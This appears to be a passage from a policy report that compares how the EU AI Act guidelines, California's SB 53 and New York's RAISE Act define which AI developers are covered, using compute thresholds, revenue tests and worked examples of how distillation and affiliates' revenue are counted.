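The Commission counts compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer includes only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer has to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Fine-tuning and other later training stages count, which matters more now that developers of reasoning models use a growing share of their compute after pre-training.

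The compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data with an AI model counts towards the 10^25 total if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes compute used for outputs the developer discards, so if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public material.

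If a developer merges several models, or starts from the parameters of an existing one, it adds the training compute of all of them to the new model's total. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the threshold, but a model made by merging them starts at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Among the things a developer can leave out are:

- evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something;
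- separate models that score outputs during training, known as reward models;
- calculations that the system repeats only to save memory;
- the training of a "teacher" model used in distillation.

These exemptions settle some questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan listed as open, including whether unsuccessful experiments count. The exemption for teacher models matters more. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommended counting the teacher's training compute, and the AI Office's draft did not address the question. The Commission excluded that compute even when the same company owns both the teacher and the student model.

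Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of private training data, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer trains a smaller student on them with 4 × 10^24 FLOP:

(2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12) + (4 × 10^24) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's own training compute is less than half the Act's threshold. Adding the teacher's would bring the total to about 5.5 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold. The exemption makes sense when the teacher is a competitor's model, whose compute the developer may not know, but it is harder to justify when one company trained both models. In that case the Commission might treat the two as one model, since it does so for everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models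 hard to tell apart. It doesn't say whether a student would therefore have the same status as its teacher.

### Estimates and the 30 percent margin

Developers can estimate total training compute by either of two standard methods, one based on the chips they used and the other on the model's design. In its draft, the AI Office applied both to a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The design-based estimate was 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate was about 2.1 × 10^22, a difference of roughly 7 percent.

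The Commission limited the short formula, six times parameters times tokens, to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The AI Office's draft had also applied it to mixture-of-experts models, counting only their active parameters. Developers of those models can still count operations per pass or use the hardware method. Under either method, low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones, so a developer cannot reduce its total by training at lower precision.

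The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent in compute estimates, which is large near a threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be using anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and so could be in the stricter tier without knowing it. The Commission allows this margin because developers often have to estimate compute before training has finished. They must document their assumptions and methods, and keep tracking their compute throughout the model's life.

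In the draft, the AI Office had asked developers to estimate only pre-training compute before the main run began. In the final text, the Commission asks for cumulative training compute at that point. A developer planning 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of later training would not have had to notify at the start under the draft, but must now do so within two weeks of making the estimate. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it.

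### What a rebuttal must show

A developer that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk for a model above 10^25 FLOP has the best chance if it argues that the model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models. It should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is still under way. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to describe the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, the tools it will use, and how much text it can handle at once.

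The Commission then decides whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a developer has a stronger case with a model trained using 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one trained using 10^26. The case for the same model also becomes stronger as the best models improve.

A developer cannot leave the stricter tier by pointing to safety measures, such as training its model to refuse dangerous requests, because in the Commission's view the underlying risk still needs continuous assessment. Google had complained in 2023 that a compute threshold would treat a carefully tested model like an untested one. The Commission accepted that result when deciding which models are covered, although careful testing does help a developer meet its duties once it is covered.

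Filing a rebuttal does not suspend those duties. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end when it tells the developer so. The developer must still notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model on other grounds.

### Legal standing and later revisions

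The guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding one. A developer may disagree with the 10^23 criterion or the one-third rule, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A developer that ignores them risks an investigation and a fine, and would then have to persuade the court that the Commission was wrong.

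These figures are also easier to change because of their informal status. The Commission needs a delegated act to move the 10^25 threshold, but it can replace the 10^23 figure or the one-third rule by amending its own guidelines. It has promised to review the guidelines as technology, the market and case law develop.

The Commission does not appear to have updated the guidelines yet. Its download page still offered the July 2025 text in May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal update from summer 2026, dates guidelines on the scope of general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, probably in error for 18 July 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists what the Commission announced as enforcement began in August 2026, including complaint tools and a new scientific adviser, but mentions no new guidelines on scope.

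The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. The Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

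## California's SB 53 and the $500 million revenue test, 2025

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. The definition of a covered developer changed at least four times before Newsom signed the new bill on 29 September. It started as a compute-cost test of $100 million. The signed law imposes duties on developers that meet a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and further duties on those that also meet a revenue test of $500 million.

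### From a cost test to 10^26 operations

In spring 2025, SB 53 dealt mainly with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, and with protections for whistleblowers at AI developers who warned the authorities about critical risks. The 27 March text defined a developer as someone who had trained a foundation model with computing power that cost at least $100 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

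SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The March text of SB 53 had no compute condition, so it could cover smaller models. At $2.88 per chip-hour and the chip speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1, $100 million buys 5 × 10^25 operations. A developer that spent that much at that price would have come under SB 53's whistleblower rules but not under SB 1047.

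By 8 July, Wiener had added safety duties and replaced the cost test with a compute threshold. The bill now applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState pointed out in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that this version had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act.

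Wiener said the companies concerned were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The compute threshold did not guarantee this, since Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost only about $70 million. A start-up with much less money than Wiener had in mind could therefore have become a "large developer" with the same duties as OpenAI.

### The $100 million revenue test of July

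The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 16 July. Its analysis for the hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), set out an amendment that Wiener had accepted. To count as a large developer, a company would also need more than $100 million in annual gross revenue, and a developer below that figure would have had no duties at all. The committee wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

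Unlike the $100 million figure in SB 1047, the $500 million figure has a known source. The committee took it from Anthropic, which had mentioned it nine days earlier in a proposal for transparency rules.

The committee presented the amendment as a response to the governor's working group, which had advised that compute might work best as a first filter. After applying such a filter, a regulator would examine the model's risks more closely, but the amendment tests the company's revenue instead. It therefore suits the committee's aim of sparing start-ups better than it answers the criticism of compute that the committee cited.

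### The rise to $500 million

The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million over the summer. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis for 20 August, describes the July text without mentioning revenue. The committee passed the bill with amendments on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the next official version, dated 2 September, contained the higher figure. The committee's amendments are therefore the most likely source of the change.

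The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the 2 September text, repeats the July sentence about smaller start-ups word for word except for the number. It gives no reason for the new figure, or for giving a company with $300 million in revenue the same protection as one with $50 million.

The public record does not show who asked for the increase. The closest thing to an explanation is in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a further hearing on the bill on 11 September. It lists the increase among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", which points to industry but does not identify a company or association.

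There is no explanation for the $500 million figure in the opponents' published arguments either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to any revenue test. They argued in a joint letter that small companies could build risky models too, and quoted the working group's warning about company-size thresholds. Raising the threshold made this problem worse because it exempted more companies. Anthropic wrote in support of the bill and welcomed its exemptions for smaller companies, but its letter mentioned no figure, and the company had referred to $100 million in July. Somebody may have asked for $500 million in private, or the committee may have chosen it without a request.

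The trade associations used DeepSeek as their example of a small company with a powerful model. SB 53 would have missed DeepSeek-V3 even without a revenue test, because the model was far below the compute threshold, so the example does not show that the revenue test was the problem.

### Two tiers instead of an exemption

Wiener's last amendments, on 5 September, split the old category of large developer in two. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

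This partly reversed the earlier narrowing. The texts of 17 July and 2 September exempted companies below the revenue figure, whereas the signed law gives them a shorter list of duties than companies above it. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical companies that have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Version (2025) | $50 million in revenue | $300 million in revenue | $2 billion in revenue |
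|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July: more than 10^26 operations | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| 17 July: 10^26 and more than $100 million in revenue | None | All duties | All duties |
| 2 September: 10^26 and more than $500 million in revenue | None | None | All duties |
| 5 September, as signed: two tiers | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The company with $50 million in revenue was worse off under the signed law than under the two earlier versions. The company with $300 million gained most from the rise to $500 million, because under the July figure it would have had every duty in the bill.

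A developer enters the lower tier when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Under the definition's wording, a company that plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run, even if it abandons the run after 4 × 10^25.

Latham & Watkins noted in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that most of the law's duties fall only on large frontier developers. Many of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its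 developer or user.

| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Respect the law's protections for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
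| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each model report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal way to raise concerns | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* lists seven items in the basic report: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None concerns safety testing, so a developer with $300 million in revenue could publish a complete report without revealing whether it had checked the model for dangerous capabilities. The report also takes little work to produce, because developers can include the information in a model card, a description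 that many already publish with a new model.

A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

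The revenue test therefore most affects what the public learns about a model before anything goes wrong. Developers on both sides of the revenue threshold must report critical safety incidents, but the duty is weaker for smaller companies because they do not face fines.

### Smaller models from large companies

Wiener also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The 8 July text covered all of a developer's foundation models if at least one was above 10^26 operations. The developer had to publish a transparency report before releasing any new foundation model. It could exclude models from its safety protocol if they posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it chose which to exclude.

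In the signed law, these duties apply only to frontier models. Suppose a large frontier developer has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then releases another trained with 3 × 10^25. The July text would have required it to publish reports on both, but the signed law requires a report only on the larger model, even if the smaller one is better at writing malicious code. The law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models, but does not require them to.

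This change may matter more than the revenue figure for the best-known companies, whose revenue was already far above $500 million. GPT-5 showed that a developer's most capable model need not be its largest, and the July text would have suited such cases better. That text was close to the compromise Ball and Ramakrishnan had described, in which one very large training run would bring a whole company under the law.

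### Whose revenue counts, and from which year

SB 53 counts the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates. Companies are affiliates if they are linked by control, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a retailer with $60 billion in revenue owns a holding company that owns a frontier developer with $20 million in revenue, the developer is in the upper tier, even if the retailer sells no AI itself.

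A frontier developer with modest revenue can also be in the upper tier, because the law adds in the revenue of its sister companies. If the developer and three sister companies each have $130 million in revenue, their total is $520 million, which is over the $500 million threshold. Heavy losses make no difference because the law counts gross revenue.

An investor's revenue counts toward the $500 million test only if the investor controls the developer or the two share a controlling owner. The definition of an affiliate does not specify what share of a company amounts to control, so a cloud provider with a large minority stake and several board seats could face a dispute over whether its revenue counts.

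The law's wording also leaves unclear when a takeover moves a frontier developer into the upper tier. Suppose a company that earned $3 billion in 2026 buys a developer in March 2027, and the developer earned only $40 million in 2026. The developer enters the upper tier as soon as the purchase is complete if the law counts the past revenue of present affiliates, but not until January 2028 if it counts only companies that were already affiliates in 2026.

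The rule on the previous calendar year is clearer. Consider an independent frontier developer that earned $150 million in 2025. In January 2026 it earns $20 million, and its monthly revenue then grows by $10 million every month:

20 + 30 + 40 + … + 130 = $900 million for the year

By April the company is earning $50 million a month, a rate of $600 million a year, and its 2026 revenue passes $500 million in September. Its status stays the same throughout 2026 because only the $150 million it earned in 2025 counts that year. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, after nine months of earning at a rate above the threshold.

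If the company's revenue then falls to $450 million in 2027, it still counts as a large frontier developer that year, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

| Year | Revenue earned that year | Revenue that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $900 million | $150 million, from 2025 | Frontier developer |
| 2027 | $450 million | $900 million, from 2026 | Large frontier developer |
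| 2028 | Not yet relevant | $450 million, from 2027 | Frontier developer |

The company has a reason to release its next frontier model in December 2026 instead of January 2027, because in January it would have to add summaries of its risk assessments to the basic report. But it would gain only a little time. From January, its safety framework must cover all its frontier models, including the one released in December, and a substantially modified version of that model would need the full report.

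The $500 million figure does not rise with inflation, unlike the compute-cost threshold in SB 1047. After ten years of 3 percent inflation, it would be worth about $372 million in today's money. The test will therefore cover slightly smaller companies each year.

### Confusion with a $100 million cost test

SB 53 has no threshold based on what a model cost to train, but Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, criticised the bill for using "an arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The California Legislature included this criticism in its analysis of the 2 September text, which had no such test.

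The association's letter also discussed safety protocols and transparency reports, which were already in the 8 July text, and by then Wiener had dropped the cost test. The passage was probably left over from an earlier letter about the March text, for which the criticism would have been accurate. The same mistake could also come from confusing the bill with SB 1047, which had a $100 million cost condition, or from misreading SB 53's own $100 million threshold, which was in the bill for part of the summer but measured the developer's revenue.

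Using a compute threshold instead of a cost test changes which companies have duties. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million is a frontier developer under SB 53, but a $100 million cost test would exempt it. A company that spends $150 million on an inefficient run of 8 × 10^25 operations would meet that cost test, but it has no duties under SB 53 unless it has also trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

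### From the Attorney General to the Department of Technology

The July text would have let California's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. This power was broader than the one in SB 1047, which would have let an agency change the compute figures but not the $100 million condition. The Attorney General could have changed the whole definition, for example by replacing compute with a test of a model's capabilities.

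In using this power, the Attorney General had to consider how early a developer could know that it was covered, how simple the rule was and whether outsiders could check it, much as the working group had advised. The definition also had to apply to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier of AI. If poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, began to pose substantial catastrophic risks, the Attorney General could only propose a solution to the legislature.

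The California Legislature still listed the power in its analysis of the 2 September text, but the 5 September version replaced it with a duty to give advice. The Department of Technology must now assess the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send the legislature any recommended changes. It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and take account of federal and international standards. The department may recommend measures other than compute and revenue, but only a new law can put them into effect. Legislative staff estimated in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final text, that this work could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

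The loss of the Attorney General's power matters most for wealthy developers that need less compute than their competitors. If a company with $3 billion in revenue built one of the world's most capable models with 4 × 10^25 operations, the Attorney General could have lowered the compute threshold to cover it, while the department can only recommend doing so. The change probably makes little difference for an equally capable model from a company with $30 million in revenue, because the Attorney General would have needed the legislature's permission to cover a company without large resources.

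Wiener's final text acknowledges that the compute threshold may become inadequate. It says smaller systems may pose risks in the future and recommends that later safety laws not rely on computing power alone, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether it has issued any early. Even if it recommends a lower compute threshold in January, the change could take most of the year to become law, since SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature.

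## New York's RAISE Act: from compute spending to revenue, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted coverage to depend on how much a developer had spent on training compute. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed their text on condition that the legislature replace most of it, including the spending test. The replacement, which uses California's revenue test, became law on 27 March 2026.

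### The spending test

Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced a Senate version with the same definitions three weeks later. Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a "frontier model" was either of two things:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
- a model that someone had produced by distilling a model of the first kind.

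The bill's main duties applied only to "large developers." A developer counted as large if it had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

The definition of the first kind of frontier model repeated SB 1047's joint test. The company-wide threshold of $100 million mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled, because any developer that had trained a model of the first kind had already spent more than that on it.

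The sponsors amended the bill twice, on 16 May and 9 June, according to Plural's bill history. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), moves the $5 million figure out of the definition of a large developer and makes it a minimum cost for distilled models. A distilled model that cost a large developer $1 million to train was a frontier model under the March text but fell outside the bill under the June text.

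The sponsors also narrowed what counted as compute cost. The March text counted compute "used in training a model", while the June text counted only the final training run. A developer that abandoned a $60 million run and then completed the model for $80 million might have reached $140 million under the March text, but only $80 million under the June text. Both versions priced compute at average US cloud rates when training began, so a foreign developer could not lower its total by using cheaper chips at home. Neither version adjusted the $100 million threshold for inflation, although SB 1047 would have.

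A third change freed newcomers from any duties until they had finished training their first frontier model. The March text required a developer to publish a safety protocol before starting a training run that would make it a large developer, but the June text applied only to a company that "has trained" a frontier model.

The June text still imposed stronger duties than SB 53. A large developer had to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The sponsors had dropped yearly audits and a section protecting whistleblowers, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains.

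The March and June texts both exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Bores explained why in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview recorded before the June amendments. He worried that commercial pressure would tempt companies to skip their own safety plans, and he didn't see the same incentive in academia. He thought the bill would apply to fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more.

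### Distillation and DeepSeek

*NY State has a new frontier model bill*, a forum post by a supporter, called the treatment of distilled models the biggest difference from earlier SB 1047-style bills. Bores said in the interview that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese company that OpenAI had accused of training its model on ChatGPT's outputs. He wanted to prevent companies, especially foreign ones, from following the first developers and introducing similar risks without similar duties.

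He acknowledged that the clause might not cover the DeepSeek model that had attracted wide attention. He believed DeepSeek had trained it on outputs from OpenAI's o1, and that o1 had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, o1 was not a frontier model, and no model distilled from it could be one either. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

Even if o1 had qualified, DeepSeek would probably have been exempt because of the company-wide total. The $5.6 million it reported for V3's final training run is just above the $5 million minimum, which may be why the sponsors chose that minimum, although Bores did not explain it. But the company would have needed to train 18 such models to spend more than $100 million. Bores presented the total as a reassurance to start-ups, which could distil as much as they liked below it. It also exempted any foreign company that made a single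 good copy of a leading model cheaply.

The clause would have had more effect on companies that were already large developers. MultiState notes that AI companies often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their main models, citing OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. If the larger model was above both thresholds and the smaller one cost more than $5 million, the developer would have had to apply its safety protocol to both. The larger model only had to be a frontier model, so New York's sponsors did not have to decide whether to add its compute to the smaller model's, a question the European Commission had to decide a month later.

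The wording on distillation left some gaps. It defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so a developer could have argued that its student model was no smaller than the teacher, or that it had used reinforcement learning. The clause also applied only to models distilled from the first kind of frontier model. If a company distilled a large model into a medium one and the medium one into a small one, the small one was arguably outside the definition.

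### The governor's rewrite

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025, according to Plural's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Her office sent back an edited version the same day, which began ten days of negotiation, The American Prospect reported. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited sources who had seen the document and said she had crossed out the original text and replaced it with language almost identical to SB 53.

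City & State (2025) reported that Hochul's version replaced the $100 million compute-cost threshold with one of $500 million in revenue. Her version also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, extended the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 15 days, and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

Legislators understood the proposal as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. City & State's sources thought a veto was likely if Hochul did not compromise, because legislative leaders would not accept a direct copy of California's SB 53. An anonymous source complained in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that SB 53 was "always meant to be a floor" and would now become a ceiling.

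The sponsors defended their bill in general terms. Gounardes compared it to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini" (Route Fifty, *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). Bores told Fox News that "AI oligarchs" were trying to buy statehouses (*Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*). Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) describes his campaign for Congress as a target of heavy spending by pro-AI groups. Neither sponsor would discuss the proposed amendments with City & State, so it is unclear how hard they fought for the spending test.

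Hochul and the legislators reached a deal by 19 December. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline, a requirement for more detailed safety plans, and a new state office to oversee the law. The deal also set higher penalties than Hochul had proposed, up to $3 million for repeat violations. The sponsors did not recover the ban on releasing dangerous models or the compute-cost test.

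Legislators therefore improved on California's duties but accepted its definition of who must follow them. Public accounts of the negotiation give no reason specific to New York for the $500 million figure. It came with the text borrowed from California, whose legislature had not explained it either.

### Signing one text on the promise of another

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December, although she and the legislature had already agreed to replace it. This is common in New York, where legislators traditionally wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it, sometimes until the end of the year. By then the legislative session has usually ended. If the governor wants changes, she can negotiate them with the sponsors and legislative leaders, sign the original, and rely on them to pass the changes the following year in a second bill, called a chapter amendment.

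According to MultiState, no law requires the legislature to keep its side of the agreement, but no legislature has failed to do so. Hochul has used the method more than any earlier governor, for about one in seven of the bills that reach her. For the RAISE Act, she put the condition in her signing memo, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

For three months, descriptions of the law differed because some covered the text Hochul had signed and others the version she had been promised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described the signed text and gave its scope as developers with more than $100 million in compute spending. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) described the promised version and gave its scope as developers reported to have more than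 $500 million in revenue.

The Senate sponsor of the chapter amendment (S8828 in the Senate, A9449 in the Assembly) introduced it on 8 January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January, according to PolicyRisk. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. By its own terms, the spending test was in force for eight days, although developers had little reason to prepare for it once both houses had voted to repeal it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

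### The definitions side by side

The amendment repealed all of the earlier text. The new definitions in the New York State Senate's published version follow SB 53's two tiers.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost | The same | More than 10^26 operations |
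| Distilled model | A frontier model at any cost, if the teacher met the test above | A frontier model if it also cost more than $5 million | No special rule |
| Developer with the main duties | One frontier model costing more than $5 million, and more than $100 million spent on frontier models in all | One frontier model, and more than $100 million spent on frontier models in all | One frontier model finished or begun, and more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates |
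| Other developers | Safety protocol before a run that would make them large developers | No duties | Basic duties after starting to train a frontier model |
| Later fine-tuning | Not mentioned in the compute threshold | Not mentioned in the compute threshold | Counts towards 10^26 |
| Universities | Exempt for academic research | The same | Exempt for academic research on AI models, but only in New York |

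Cooley's comparison of the old and new laws wrongly includes the $5 million condition in the signed law's definition of a large developer, and wrongly lists audits and whistleblower protections among that law's requirements. Those features come from the March 2025 text, and the sponsors changed or removed them before the legislature voted.

### Who escaped

Developers with a lot of capital and few sales gained the most from the revenue test. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company. The June text could have applied to it in full if it had trained a large enough model, even with no sales. Under the amended law, such a company has only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million. It has to publish a report when it releases a frontier model, but if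 it uses the model only internally, its main duty is to report critical safety incidents.

As in California, only large frontier developers face the civil penalty, so a laboratory without sales would owe no penalty for failing to report an incident.

City & State expected the change to exclude Chinese companies too, since they often have lower revenue. It would exclude an independent company with a large model and small sales, but not a developer inside a group such as Alibaba, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and does not limit the count to sales in New York or the United States. As in California, the revenue test made no difference to DeepSeek-V3 because the model was below the compute threshold.

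Makers of distilled models escaped the law's requirements more completely. A distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is no longer a frontier model, even if its teacher was one, and regardless of whether one of the largest American companies or a foreign imitator made it. Reported accounts of the negotiation do not discuss the distillation clause separately. It probably disappeared simply because SB 53 had no equivalent.

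In February 2026, after the Senate had voted on the amendment but before the Assembly had, OpenAI wrote to US lawmakers accusing DeepSeek of copying American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using distillation to extract Claude's capabilities, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

### Who gained coverage

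The amended law also covers some developers that the June text left out, because it has no cost condition. A start-up that spent $90 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the June text, but has the basic ones under the amended law. A company with the same model and $2 billion in revenue goes from no duties to all of them.

| Hypothetical developer | June 2025 text | Amended law |
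|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without sales, with a 2 × 10^26 model that cost $150 million | Main duties | Basic duties |
| Start-up with a 2 × 10^26 model that cost $90 million and $50 million in revenue | None | Basic duties |
| Company with the same $90 million model and $2 billion in revenue | None | Main duties |
| Company with ten models distilled from a frontier model at $12 million each, all below 10^26 | Main duties | None |

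The number of models covered only because of the amendment should grow as computing gets cheaper. The June text's cost condition, like SB 1047's, would have exempted larger and larger models, while the amended law applies from 10^26 operations regardless of training cost.

Counting training done after pre-training may put a few more models above the threshold. For example, if a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold, although neither stage is on its own. The June text did not specify whether to add the stages together. Its cost test covered only the "final training run", which is unclear for a model trained in several stages.

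Cooley advises companies that fine-tune other developers' frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. It probably doesn't apply to most of them, because a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. That wording suggests that a company counts only its own compute, so one that adds 10^24 operations to another developer's 2 × 10^26 model would not be covered.

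Universities outside New York lost their exemption. One that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and made it available in New York would be a frontier developer, and a rich university could also pass the revenue threshold. New York universities remain exempt for academic research on AI models, as does Empire AI, the state's public-private research consortium. The change is unlikely to matter soon, because a 10^26 training run costs tens of millions of dollars.

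### Spending or a common standard

The argument for measuring compute spending was that it tracks the activity that creates the risk, which can come years before any sales. Even without a revenue threshold, the test also protected small companies. Bores said he deliberately chose $100 million because critics of earlier bills feared those bills would affect start-ups.

Bores's own account of the risk, however, gives some support to a revenue test. He expected the bill to apply almost entirely to public companies, along with a few very well-funded private ones, and worried that the pressure of quarterly profits would lead them to cut corners. A laboratory with no sales doesn't face that pressure. But Bores also mentioned the temptation to skip a test when a company is two months behind in the race to build more advanced AI, and a laboratory with no sales would face that temptation just as much.

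Supporters of matching California wanted to avoid different rules in each state. One told City & State that similar frameworks in the two states would amount to a national standard. Fox News listed Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC among the supporters of alignment. The argument was more persuasive in December 2025 because President Trump had just issued an executive order against a patchwork of state AI laws. Bores had used the same reasoning in an earlier bill on tech workers' inventions. He copied California's rule exactly, and the industry supported the bill even though it limited what companies could do.

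This argument supports matching duties more than matching thresholds. Both states would have covered the largest developers under either test, so a spending test in New York would have given them no extra work. It would have affected companies that California mostly leaves alone, such as the laboratory without sales, and those companies would have had to follow only New York's full requirements. The final deal instead copied California's thresholds but kept different duties. A large frontier developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, where it must also file an ownership statement and help pay for the new office.

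The two states' definitions may diverge, since each state has its own yearly review. New York's new office will start issuing reports, with any recommended updates, in 2028.

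## The dispute over raising the EU's 10^25 threshold, 2025 to 2026

The Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act, whereas changing the thresholds in California and New York requires a new law. France and Germany have pressed since 2025 for a higher threshold, which would free some developers from the systemic-risk duties. The Commission has been considering a change since early 2025 but does not appear to have made one by December 2026.

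### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

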